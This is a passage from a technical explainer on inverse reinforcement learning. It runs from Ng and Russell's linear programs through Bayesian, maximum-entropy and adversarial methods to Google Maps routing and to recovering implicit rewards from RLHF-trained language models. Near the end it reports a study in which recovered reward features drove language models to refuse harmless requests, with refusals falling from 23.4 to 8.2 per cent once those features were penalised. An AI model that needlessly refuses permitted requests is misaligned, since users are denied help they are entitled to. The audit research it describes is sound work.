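Ng and Russell call the existence of so many solutions degeneracy, and the zero reward is the clearest example. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but, as Vaidyanath explains, it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. In the two rooms, this requirement removes the diagonal but keeps (0, 0.000001). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one. This excludes the zero reward but still allows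 a reward that is the same everywhere, which is no more informative.

The 2000 paper uses two rules of thumb instead. The first is that a deviation from the observed policy should cost as much as possible. For every state, take the gap between the return from a₁ and the return from the next-best action, and make the sum of these gaps, the margin, as large as possible. The other rule is that the rewards themselves should be small, other things being equal, because small rewards are "simpler". Together they give this problem:

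maximise Σₛ minₐ [ (P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the theorem's inequalities and |R(s)| ≤ R_max

P₁(s) is the row of P₁ for state s, and the minimum is over all actions except a₁. R_max is a limit on the size of any reward, and λ sets how heavily large rewards count against a solution. (The true gaps in return are γ times the bracketed terms, but leaving out the γ only changes the scale of λ.)

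Minimums and absolute values are not linear, but a standard method expresses them using helper variables and linear constraints. Each state has a helper variable that can be no larger than any of that state's gaps, so maximising raises it until it equals the smallest gap. A second set of helper variables handles the absolute values in a similar way. The result is an ordinary linear program that anyone with the policy and the dynamics, including an adversary, can run.

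In the two-room world both gaps are R(B) − R(A), so with R_max at 1 the program maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

Raising R(B) from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the margin and λ to the penalty. Lowering R(A) from 0 to −1 has the same effect. If λ is below 2, both changes improve the objective and the program returns (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, neither does, and it returns (0, 0). If λ is exactly 2, all rewards with R(A) between −1 and 0 and R(B) between 0 and 1 tie, including both the true reward and (0, 0).

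The error does little harm here. Doubling the true reward and subtracting 1 from each room gives (−1, 1), so (−1, 1) ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This depends on the world being very small. With only two rooms and rewards that don't depend on the action, any reward that favours B is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

The sudden change at λ = 2 is typical. Ng and Russell found that there is always a threshold, λ₀, above which the program returns zero and below which the solution stays well away from zero. This happens because doubling every reward doubles both the margin and the penalty, so the program can raise any positive score by scaling the reward up until it hits R_max. If no feasible reward has a positive score, zero is the best available. The threshold is therefore the largest margin that a feasible reward can achieve per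 unit of total reward. Ng and Russell recommend setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

### What the penalty assumes

A corridor of three rooms shows this advice at its best. The agent can go west or east, walking into a wall leaves it where it is, and γ is again 0.9. The agent always goes east. Writing w, m and e for the rewards of the west, middle and east rooms, the three gaps are:

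- in the west room, 0.9e + 0.1m − w
- in the middle room, 1.9e − 0.9m − w
- in the east room, e − m

They add up to 3.8e − 1.8m − 2w. Each room now has its own price, and the program drops the rooms one at a time as the penalty rises:

| Penalty λ | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

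If the true reward is 1 in the east room and 0 elsewhere, a penalty just below 3.8 recovers it exactly. If the middle room is worth 0.5 instead, the agent still always goes east, so the program receives the same input and returns the same answer, which is now wrong. Locking the door to the east room would reveal the error, because an agent with the true reward would then head for the middle room, while one with the recovered reward would have no preference among the remaining rooms.

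A penalty on the sum of absolute rewards tends to produce solutions in which most states have a reward of zero, as The Gradient notes. These rewards also take the fewest bits to write down. The penalty therefore turns Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is a succinct definition of the task into an assumption about which feasible reward is the true one. A designer who wants a short specification has good reason to make this assumption, but a biologist studying a bee has much less, because most of what a bee encounters may matter to it.

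The margin rule is open to a similar doubt, because an agent can be optimal even when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best, though a teacher might well prefer rewards that heavily penalize mistakes. Ng and Russell present both rules as heuristics and allow for others. Later methods such as maximum entropy replaced these two rules.

### Rewards built from features

The program needs one unknown for each state, so it cannot handle a world with infinitely many, such as a car whose position and speed can take any value. For these, Ng and Russell restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features:

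R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

Each feature φᵢ is a function that the designer chooses in advance, so only the d weights are unknown. For driving, a feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise.

The method works because value is linear in the reward. Let Vᵢ be the policy's value function if feature i were the whole reward. Then the policy's value under the weighted sum is α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, with the same weights. A computer can estimate each Vᵢ once, before the weights are known, and the value of every state is then a linear expression in those weights. The theorem's inequality requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after action a₁ as after action a.

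Two difficulties remain. An infinite world has infinitely many such inequalities, so the algorithm checks them only at a large but finite sample of states, S₀. And the chosen features may be unable to express any reward that explains the policy, apart from zero. Ng and Russell therefore allow violations but charge for them. The program maximises

Σ over s in S₀ of minₐ p( E[V(s′) after a₁] − E[V(s′) after a] )

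with every weight between −1 and 1, where p(x) = x if x is zero or more and p(x) = 2x if it is negative. A violation thus counts double. Since p(x) is always the smaller of x and 2x, the helper variables can handle it too, and the problem is still a linear program.

As Fischer points out, the figure of 2 is a heuristic choice, and it can determine the result. For example, an agent might be in a corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, where it can go west, go east or stay. It walks to room 4 and stays there. If the only feature is the room's number, the reward is α times that number. The agent should then continue to room 5 if α is positive and go to room 1 if α is negative, so neither case explains why it stays in room 4.

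With γ at 0.9 and α at 1, the agent's choices in rooms 1, 2 and 3 beat the next-best action by 2.71, 1.9 and 1. In rooms 4 and 5 they fall short by 1 each. If shortfalls count double, the total is 5.61 − 4 = 1.61, which is better than the total of zero at α = 0, so the program returns α = 1. If they count triple, the total is 5.61 − 6 = −0.39, and the program returns α = 0. Setting α to 1 gives a reasonable summary of an agent that mostly goes east, but the observed policy is not optimal under that reward. A program that can violate the theorem's inequalities may return a reward outside the feasible set, so the observer has to check.

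### Learning from recorded trajectories

So far the observer has known the whole policy. In practice the observer usually has only a record of what the agent did from some starting points, which leaves out the states the agent never reached. How much this matters depends on the record. According to *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a single demonstration that starts in the top right cell of the grid of white and shaded cells yields the same constraints on the reward as the entire policy, while demonstrations from other cells can yield fewer.

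Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from such records. It needs a simulator in which to try other policies and a method that finds the best policy for any given reward, but it does not need an explicit table of transition probabilities. It also assumes a single starting state, s₀. This does not restrict the algorithm, because one can add a dummy state from which every action leads to the real starting states with the right probabilities.

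For each feature, the algorithm adds up the feature's values along a recorded trajectory, with the usual discounting:

V̂ᵢ(s₀) = φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …

It averages these totals over m trajectories. The estimated value of the policy is again the weighted sum α₁V̂₁ + … + α_dV̂_d. The algorithm then goes round a loop:

1. Start with the expert's totals and those of one randomly chosen policy.
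2. Use linear programming to find weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the sum of p(expert's value − candidate's value) over all the candidate policies so far.
3. Find the best policy for the resulting reward and estimate its totals in the simulator.
4. Add this policy to the candidates and return to step 2, until the reward is satisfactory.

This algorithm compares whole policies from one starting state, whereas the earlier ones compared single actions in every state. There are too many policies to compare the expert with all of them, so the loop adds only those that look best under the current guess at the reward.

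Suppose the two-room world has one feature for each room, equal to 1 in that room and 0 in the other. If the recorded agent starts in B and stays there, its feature totals are 0 for A and 10 for B. If the first random candidate also stays in B, its totals are identical and every reward fits equally well. The program might then return a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. The best policy for that reward is to leave B at once and remain in A, with totals of 9 for A and 1 for B. When this policy becomes the candidate in the next round, the gap in total reward between the recorded agent and the candidate is 9R(B) − 9R(A), and the program corrects the reward to −1 for A and 1 for B.

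The algorithm reaches this answer without data on what the agent would do in A, because it assumes that the agent's behaviour is optimal from where it started. It has no definite stopping rule, and in the paper the user decides when the reward is good enough.

### The three experiments

Ng and Russell tried each algorithm on a simulated problem whose true reward they knew. The first problem was a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left square and has to reach the top-right one, which gives a reward of 1. Once there, it cannot leave. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The algorithm received the optimal policy and the dynamics and had to find the reward for each of the 25 squares.

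With three alternative actions in each square, the theorem gives 75 inequalities. The three for the goal square hold for any reward, because all actions have the same result there, so 72 remain to constrain the reward. The random moves are the same for every action, so they cancel in P₁ − Pₐ and affect the inequalities only through the values.

As the penalty increased, the recovered reward became simpler. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's public reimplementation of the paper, recovered a reward for this grid close to the true one. The true reward is zero in all squares but one, which is the kind of reward the penalty selects. The experiment shows that the method can find such a reward among the many that fit the policy, but it doesn't test the method on rewards that are nonzero in several squares.

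Ng and Russell tested the algorithm for features on the mountain car, in which a car starts in a valley and must reach the top of a hill. The car's state is its position and velocity, both continuous, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it arrives, without discounting. Ng and Russell computed the policy on a 120 by 120 grid of states. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves over position alone, so the program had 26 unknowns and the reward could not depend on speed. The recovered reward captured the structure of the true one.

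They also ran a version with the goal at the bottom of the valley, a reward of 1 in the goal area and 0 elsewhere, and γ at 0.99. This reward is harder to represent with the features, because the weighted curves have to form a bump in the right place, whereas in the original task the true reward is the same at every position short of the goal. The features suited both versions, since the true reward depended only on position and the designers had supplied position as the input. In the corridor example, by contrast, the only available feature could not explain where the agent stopped.

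For the trajectory algorithm, Ng and Russell turned the grid into a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, then random noise shifts each coordinate by up to 0.1 either way. The reward is 1 in the top-right corner, where both coordinates are between 0.8 and 1, and 0 everywhere else. Unlike in the first grid, the agent can leave the goal. The features were a 15 by 15 array of two-dimensional bell-shaped curves, so there were 225 unknown weights. The discount factor γ was 0.9.

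The algorithm evaluated each policy with 5,000 simulated trajectories of 30 steps each. Stopping after 30 steps loses little, because all later steps together carry only about 4 per cent of the total discounted weight. The resulting 150,000 steps are still a lot of data for such a simple task, and the algorithm needs a new batch for every candidate policy. A simulator can supply these batches, but an observer of a real animal would have only the expert's trajectories and would have to build the simulator first.

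Ng and Russell then computed the best policy for the recovered reward and compared it with the true optimal policy. The two policies differed 3 to 10 per cent of the time, but there was no significant difference in the true reward they earned. This is possible because some choices hardly affect the reward. For example, an agent near the diagonal of the square can go north and then east, or east and then north, and arrive at about the same time.

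This experiment is the most informative because it measures how much an apprentice would lose by relying on the recovered reward, whereas the others compare the shapes of two reward functions. But it measures that loss only in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and many rewards would pass that test, including any that merely encoded the policy. To find out whether the recovered reward defines the task in a transferable way, Ng and Russell would have had to change the dynamics and use that reward to compute a new policy, as in the example of the rewired rooms.

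### Open questions

All three algorithms assume that the agent is optimal. Ng and Russell listed this among the problems for later work, and wanted a way to allow for noise in both the observer's measurements and the agent's choice of actions. In the two-room world, a single recording error is enough to rule out the true reward. Suppose the observer records "stay" instead of "switch" in A. The recorded policy is then "always stay", which fits only rewards with R(A) = R(B). The set of fitting rewards shrinks from a half-plane to a line that doesn't contain the true reward, and for any positive λ the linear program returns a reward of zero everywhere.

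When behaviour is far from optimal, there may be no informative reward that explains all of it. Ng and Russell suggested looking for "locally consistent" rewards, each of which explains what the agent does in one region of the state space. If a driver is skilled on motorways but confused in towns, a sensible reward function might fit the motorway driving even if none fits the whole journey. But as an observer allows more regions, each reward predicts less beyond its own region, and the collection comes closer to a description of the policy.

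They also asked for rewards that are easy to learn from, which need not be the simple ones. A single reward of 1 at the far corner of a large grid is simple, but a learner that explores at random may wander for a long time before receiving it. Small rewards along the way can speed up learning, and potential shaping, a way of adding them without changing the optimal policies, was already available. The linear program's penalty instead removes intermediate rewards wherever it can, so an apprentice who receives the program's output may have the right task but still take a long time to learn it.

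## Later methods for choosing one reward among many

Later methods use rules other than large margins and small rewards to choose from the feasible set, and some do not depend on finding the agent's reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Ng and Russell's claim as their reason for learning a reward instead of copying the expert's actions. However, their method guarantees a good policy without necessarily recovering the expert's reward.

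### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng keep the weighted sum of features, so a policy's return is w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ the policy's discounted feature totals. Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. If the totals are merely close, the returns are close too:

|w · μ − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

Here μ_E stands for the expert's totals, ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, and ε for the largest distance allowed between the two sets of totals. The last step requires the weights' absolute values to sum to at most 1, which only fixes the scale of the reward. An apprentice whose totals are within ε of the expert's therefore earns a return at most ε below the expert's, even if it never learns the weights.

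The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, moves a point μ̄ towards μ_E:

1. Pick a random policy and set μ̄ to its feature totals.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
3. Find the best policy for the reward w · φ(s) and calculate its totals, μ.
4. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through the old μ̄ and μ. Return to step 2.

The final μ̄ belongs to a mixture of the policies found along the way. The apprentice draws one of them at random at the start and follows it throughout.

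Suppose the expert in the two-room world picks B only 90 per cent of the time, whichever room it is in. Starting in A, its totals are 1.9 for A and 8.1 for B. If the random policy is "always stay", with totals of 10 and 0, the first reward is −8.1 for A and 8.1 for B. The best policy for that reward goes to B and stays, with totals of 1 and 9. The line from (10, 0) to (1, 9) passes through (1.9, 8.1), so the method stops with a perfect match.

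The resulting apprentice stays in A forever in one run out of ten, and in the other nine it goes straight to B and stays there. Its average reward is exactly the same as the expert's, although the expert never behaves this way. The weights have shrunk to zero because they measure the remaining distance between the apprentice and the expert.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)), where k is the number of features. The apprentice must also estimate the expert's totals from recordings. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

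m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

recorded trajectories. For the two rooms, with ε at 1 and δ at 0.05, that makes 1,753. This is a worst-case figure, and the experiments needed far fewer.

One experiment used a 128 by 128 grid with rewards in a few of its 64 blocks. The apprentice approached the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied the expert's actions. The apprentice had the dynamics and a planner, which the copying methods did not use, so this experiment has the same bias as the comparison in the rewired rooms.

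The other experiment used a motorway simulator where the car travels faster than all other traffic. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions and prefer the right lane) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the policies and picked one for each style. All five reproduced the intended style.

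The weights mostly look sensible. A collision has a weight of −0.08 in the nice style and 0.23 in the nasty one. In another style, where the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the left lane has a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51. The driver never used either lane, so nothing in the recording shows that the right lane is worse. Abbeel and Ng concede that "we may never recover the expert's reward function" and that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

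### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do treat the reward as the thing to be found, but they return a probability distribution over rewards. They assume that the agent is more likely to take an action the higher its optimal Q-value (its return if the agent acts optimally afterwards):

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

The number α expresses confidence in the agent. At zero the agent acts at random, and as α grows it approaches perfection. Multiplying these probabilities over all recorded actions gives the likelihood of the record. Bayes' theorem then combines the likelihood with a prior, which is the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour:

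P(R | record) ∝ P(record | R) × P(R)

In the two-room world, going to B instead of A changes the return by 0.9 times the reward gap, R(B) − R(A). With α at 1, each recorded choice of B multiplies the odds of a gap of 1 over a gap of −1 by about 2.5. If the two gaps were equally probable beforehand, a record of nine choices of B and one of A makes the odds about 1,340 to 1 in favour of the gap of 1. A single recording error does not rule out the true reward here, whereas it did in Ng and Russell's linear program.

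The rewards (0, 1) and (5, 6) both have a gap of 1, however, so no number of recordings can separate them, and only the prior decides between them. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors: a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, a Laplace distribution when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta distribution for tasks with a few valuable goals. For adventure games they use a prior in which neighbouring states have related rewards, and it outperforms priors that leave out this relationship.

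They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. It returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the agent is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy. The penalty on large rewards is thus equivalent to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

An apprentice still has to act on one policy. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward. This holds because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over all the rewards equals its value under the average reward. However, the average reward can describe the agent poorly. In one of their examples, the behaviour suggests that one of three states has a high reward but doesn't reveal which, and the average spreads the reward over all three.

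Computing the average exactly is hard, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through possible rewards and visits the probable ones more often. It keeps the current best policy in memory, since a small change in the reward usually requires only a small correction to the policy. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the average reward was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's solution was, even though one agent was still learning and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speeds up the search by walking through values instead, because finding a reward from values takes much less computation than finding values from a reward. It also extends the method to continuous states.

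### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that matching feature totals leaves two ambiguities. Many rewards fit each policy, and many policies fit the same totals, as the apprentice that sometimes never left A illustrates. They resolve the second ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions that fit the data, choose the one that is least committed to anything else. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the problem is to

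maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) is its feature totals, and f̃ is the average totals of the recorded paths. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number to each constraint. If w contains the multipliers for the features and c is the one for the total probability, setting the derivative to zero gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + c = 0, and therefore

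P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

Dividing by Z(w), the sum of exp(w · f(ζ)) over all paths, makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers behave exactly like reward weights, although the derivation doesn't assume that the agent has a reward. Two paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded paths, L(w). Its gradient is the difference between the expert's feature totals and the model's:

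∇L = f̃ − Σₛ Dₛ φ(s)

Dₛ is the expected number of visits to state s under the current weights. If the expert encounters a feature more often than the model predicts, that feature's weight goes up. When each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global one, so gradient ascent with small steps leads to the best fit. At the maximum, the model's expected feature totals match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies too.

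For example, suppose an agent starts in A and makes two moves, and rewards are not discounted. Let g be the reward gap between B and A, and suppose that 90 per cent of recorded moves end in B.

| Rooms after the two moves | Relative weight | Probability at the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1% |
| A, B | e^g | 9% |
| B, A | e^g | 9% |
| B, B | e^2g | 81% |

The fit requires e^g = 9, so g = ln 9, or about 2.20. Gradient ascent starts from zero weights, which make the four paths equally probable. The expected number of visits to B is then 1 per trip, while the recorded average is 1.8, so the gradient is 0.8 for B and −0.8 for A. With a step size of 1, the gap g rises to 1.6, then to 1.87, and continues towards 2.20.

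The two parts of the gradient always sum to zero, so the sum of the weights never changes. Starting from zero, the weights end at −1.10 and 1.10, and starting from 5 and 5, they end at 3.90 and 6.10. The difference between them is 2.20 in both cases because the data determine it, but their sum depends on the starting guess.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them is out of the question for longer trips. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm avoids this:

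1. Give every possible final state a weight of Z = 1. Working backwards one step at a time, calculate Z(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(R(s)) Z(s′) for each action, and add up the actions to get Z(s).
2. Set the probability of each action to Z(s, a)/Z(s).
3. Working forwards from the starting state, use these probabilities and the dynamics to find how likely the agent is to be in each state at each step.
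4. Add up the steps to get Dₛ, calculate the gradient, adjust the weights and repeat.

The backward pass resembles value iteration, except that it sums over actions where value iteration takes the best one.

Ramachandran and Amir's model also uses exponentials, but applies them to single actions instead of whole paths. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road. The action model divides the probability evenly at the first junction, which gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The path model gives each route a third.

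Ziebart and colleagues tested this difference on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the reward used 22 features, such as road type, speed and the sharpness of turns. The models learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403, given the start and destination:

| Method | Distance matching the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% matching |
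|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning costs accounts for most of the improvement over the fastest route, and modelling paths instead of actions adds only about one percentage point of distance. The path model also assigned higher probabilities to the routes that drivers took. These results test prediction, because nobody knows the drivers' true costs. An observer can use the same model to estimate a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

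### Random outcomes and the gap of 2.44

The 2008 algorithm is only approximate when actions have uncertain outcomes, because it can treat chance outcomes as if the agent had chosen them. Suppose one action always earns 2, and another earns 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both earn 2 on average. The algorithm gives the first a weight of e², about 7.4, and the second a weight of (e⁴ + 1)/2, about 27.8, so it predicts that the agent will choose the second action 79 per cent of the time.

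Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrects this. It maximises the entropy of the agent's choices given only what the agent knows at the time, and leaves the dynamics to chance. With discounting, the result is a softened Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

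Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. An average over outcomes replaces the sum of exponentials, so the two actions in the example are now equally likely.

In the two-room world, both rooms offer the same moves, so V(B) − V(A) equals R(B) − R(A). The Q-values of going to B and going to A therefore differ by 0.9 times the reward gap. An agent that picks B 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, which gives

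exp(0.9 × gap) = 9, so gap = ln 9 / 0.9 ≈ 2.44

The gap is larger than the 2.20 of the undiscounted example because the reward in the next room now counts for only 0.9 of its value. Other frequencies give other gaps:

| How often the agent picks B | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 71% | 1 |
| 90% | 2.44 |
| 99% | 5.11 |
| Always | No finite value |

Ng and Russell's theorem left a half-plane of possible rewards, which the maximum entropy model narrows to a line, R(B) = R(A) + 2.44. The extra information comes entirely from the agent's mistakes, whose frequency depends on how much reward they lose. If the agent never made a mistake, the estimated gap between R(A) and R(B) would grow without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this. The fitting procedure that Ziebart and colleagues used in 2008 has an effect similar to a penalty on absolute values, much like the one in Ng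 and Russell's program.

The figure of 2.44 also assumes a temperature of 1. The temperature divides the Q-values before they are exponentiated, and a higher temperature makes choices more random. At a temperature of 2, the same behaviour implies a gap of 4.88.

### Neural networks and adversaries

Deep versions of the model replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The training signal is still the difference between how often the expert and the model visit each state, but the likelihood may now have local maxima that are not the global maximum.

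Adversarial methods turn the search into a game. One player looks for a reward under which the expert scores higher than the apprentice, and the other improves the apprentice's policy. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, the first player is a network that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the apprentice's, and its output serves as the apprentice's reward. Once the imitation is perfect, the network cannot distinguish the two and the reward is the same everywhere, so the method, like the projection method, yields a policy rather than a reward. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine designed adversarial IRL in 2018 to keep a reward that can transfer to other environments.

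### Routes for Google Maps

The Google Maps project mentioned at the beginning gives clear practical support to Ng and Russell's claim. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) modelled the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states. They chose to learn a reward because destinations vary from trip to trip. As in the maze with many goals, one table of rewards serves every destination, whereas storing a policy for each would take 200 million times as many entries. They could also calculate the reward of each road segment once, store it, and use a fast route-finding program to plan each trip.

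The reported gains of 16 to 24 per cent are relative. For driving worldwide, 49.6 per cent of predicted routes exactly matched the driver's, compared with 42.8 per cent for the fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties.

The receding horizon inverse planning algorithm assumes that drivers weigh all routes for the next H steps and follow the single best route after that. It reduces to a maximum margin method when H is 0, to Bayesian IRL when H is 1, and to maximum entropy when H is infinite. A horizon of 10 worked best and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. It also avoided a numerical problem that arises when road costs are close to zero, where endless loops add so little cost that the sum over all paths can become infinite.

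The choice between these rules made little difference to accuracy. In nine test cities, with the largest reward model, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9 per cent of driving routes exactly, maximum entropy 50.1 and the new method 50.3. The form of the reward mattered more:

| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches in the nine cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route plus penalties | Hand-tuned | 42.7% |
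| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate number for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Network and separate numbers | 360 million | 50.3% |

A few thousand numbers achieve over a third of the improvement, but the best reward for driving is very long. Some of its length has nothing to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which compensated for the map's error and would be wrong once someone fixed the map.

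### Rewards implicit in language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses and use it to score new ones. They then train the language model to score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original version. Researchers have recently tried to infer the reward from the finished model. In experiments, they can check the inferred reward against the one they chose for training.

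The maximum entropy assumption fits this case unusually well. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model for the training objective is

π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the original model and π_E the trained one. This is Ziebart's exponential form, with the original model as the starting point. If training makes one response nine times as probable and leaves another unchanged, their rewards differ by β ln 9. The behaviour doesn't reveal the overall level of reward for a prompt, because Z(x) absorbs it.

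In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then used a maximum margin method to recover their rewards. In its basic form, the loss counts a wrongly ordered pair of responses double, the same rule of thumb that Ng and Russell used in 2000. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers had paired toxic with non-toxic text, so the method did not have to identify toxicity as the relevant difference.

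They also retrained the original models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, this reduced the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, while training on the true reward reduced it to 6.7 per cent. The larger model is a weaker test, because even the true reward only reduced its probability of toxic output from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent. The method produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model. Eight performed similarly well, although some of these mainly punished toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

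Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address this ambiguity with a Bayesian method, applied to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They split the data into five rounds and used the distribution over rewards from each round as the prior for the next. The distribution narrowed every time. A model trained on the average reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments and repetition. Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. These training results are better evidence for the method than the narrowing, since a distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer. On helpfulness, which is harder to define, the inferred reward ordered about 73 per cent of pairs correctly.

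*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest match to known rewards. It trains a network to pick out the RLHF-trained model's response from a group of five, where the other four come from the original model. All five answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and the network's scores can serve as rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter model and five different reward models, the rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

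Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new models to the originals 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean it could not tell them apart. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, did slightly better, at 49.6 per cent against 48.1, so copying the behaviour did not require recovering the reward.

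Its advantage was that the researchers could split it into features. They identified those that rewarded needless refusals and penalised them in further training, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. For this purpose, Beigi and colleagues need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to cases where the inferred reward is wrong or uncertain.

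A model can have an implicit reward without being trained by reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that ordinary fine-tuning on expert text, which trains a model to predict each next token (a word or part of one), is equivalent to a form of IRL, and recovers a reward for every token from the fine-tuned model. This is not very surprising, because under the maximum entropy model without discounting, any policy that gives every action some probability fits the reward ln π(a | s), another reward that merely copies the policy by taking the logarithm of its action probabilities.

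*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for rewards that people can read. A language model proposes reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search keeps and improves those that best explain the expert's behaviour. The method found accurate rewards for simulated robots, simple grid worlds and tasks on Android phones. It favours rewards that someone could plausibly have written as a program, so it is better suited to engineered tasks than to modelling the drivers of Nottingham.

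## What behaviour can pin down, and whether it transfers

The agent with the true reward function did as well in the rewired rooms as it had before. But an apprentice or a spy has only a reward inferred from behaviour, usually in a single environment. Whether that reward transfers depends on how much the behaviour revealed about the true one.

Suppose the two-room world has a third room, C, which gives a reward of 5 per step but is sealed, so nobody can enter or leave it. The agent goes to B and stays there, as before. Its behaviour doesn't constrain the reward in C. Even its complete policy wouldn't, because every action in C has the same result. A method that prefers small rewards, such as Ng and Russell's linear program, sets the reward in C to 0. Suppose it also finds the correct rewards for A and B.

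Then someone opens a door from B to C. An agent that walks through it earns 1 on the first step and 5 on every later one, for a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. An agent with either the recovered reward or a copy of the old policy stays in B, for a return of 10.

A Bayesian observer would at least know that it had learned nothing about C's reward, since its distribution for that reward would still be as wide as the prior. But the decision to go through the door would depend only on the prior. The apprentice should go if the prior's average for C is above 1, and more watching while the door is sealed would not change that average.

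### Potential shaping

Behaviour also leaves gaps in rooms that the agent visits all the time. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

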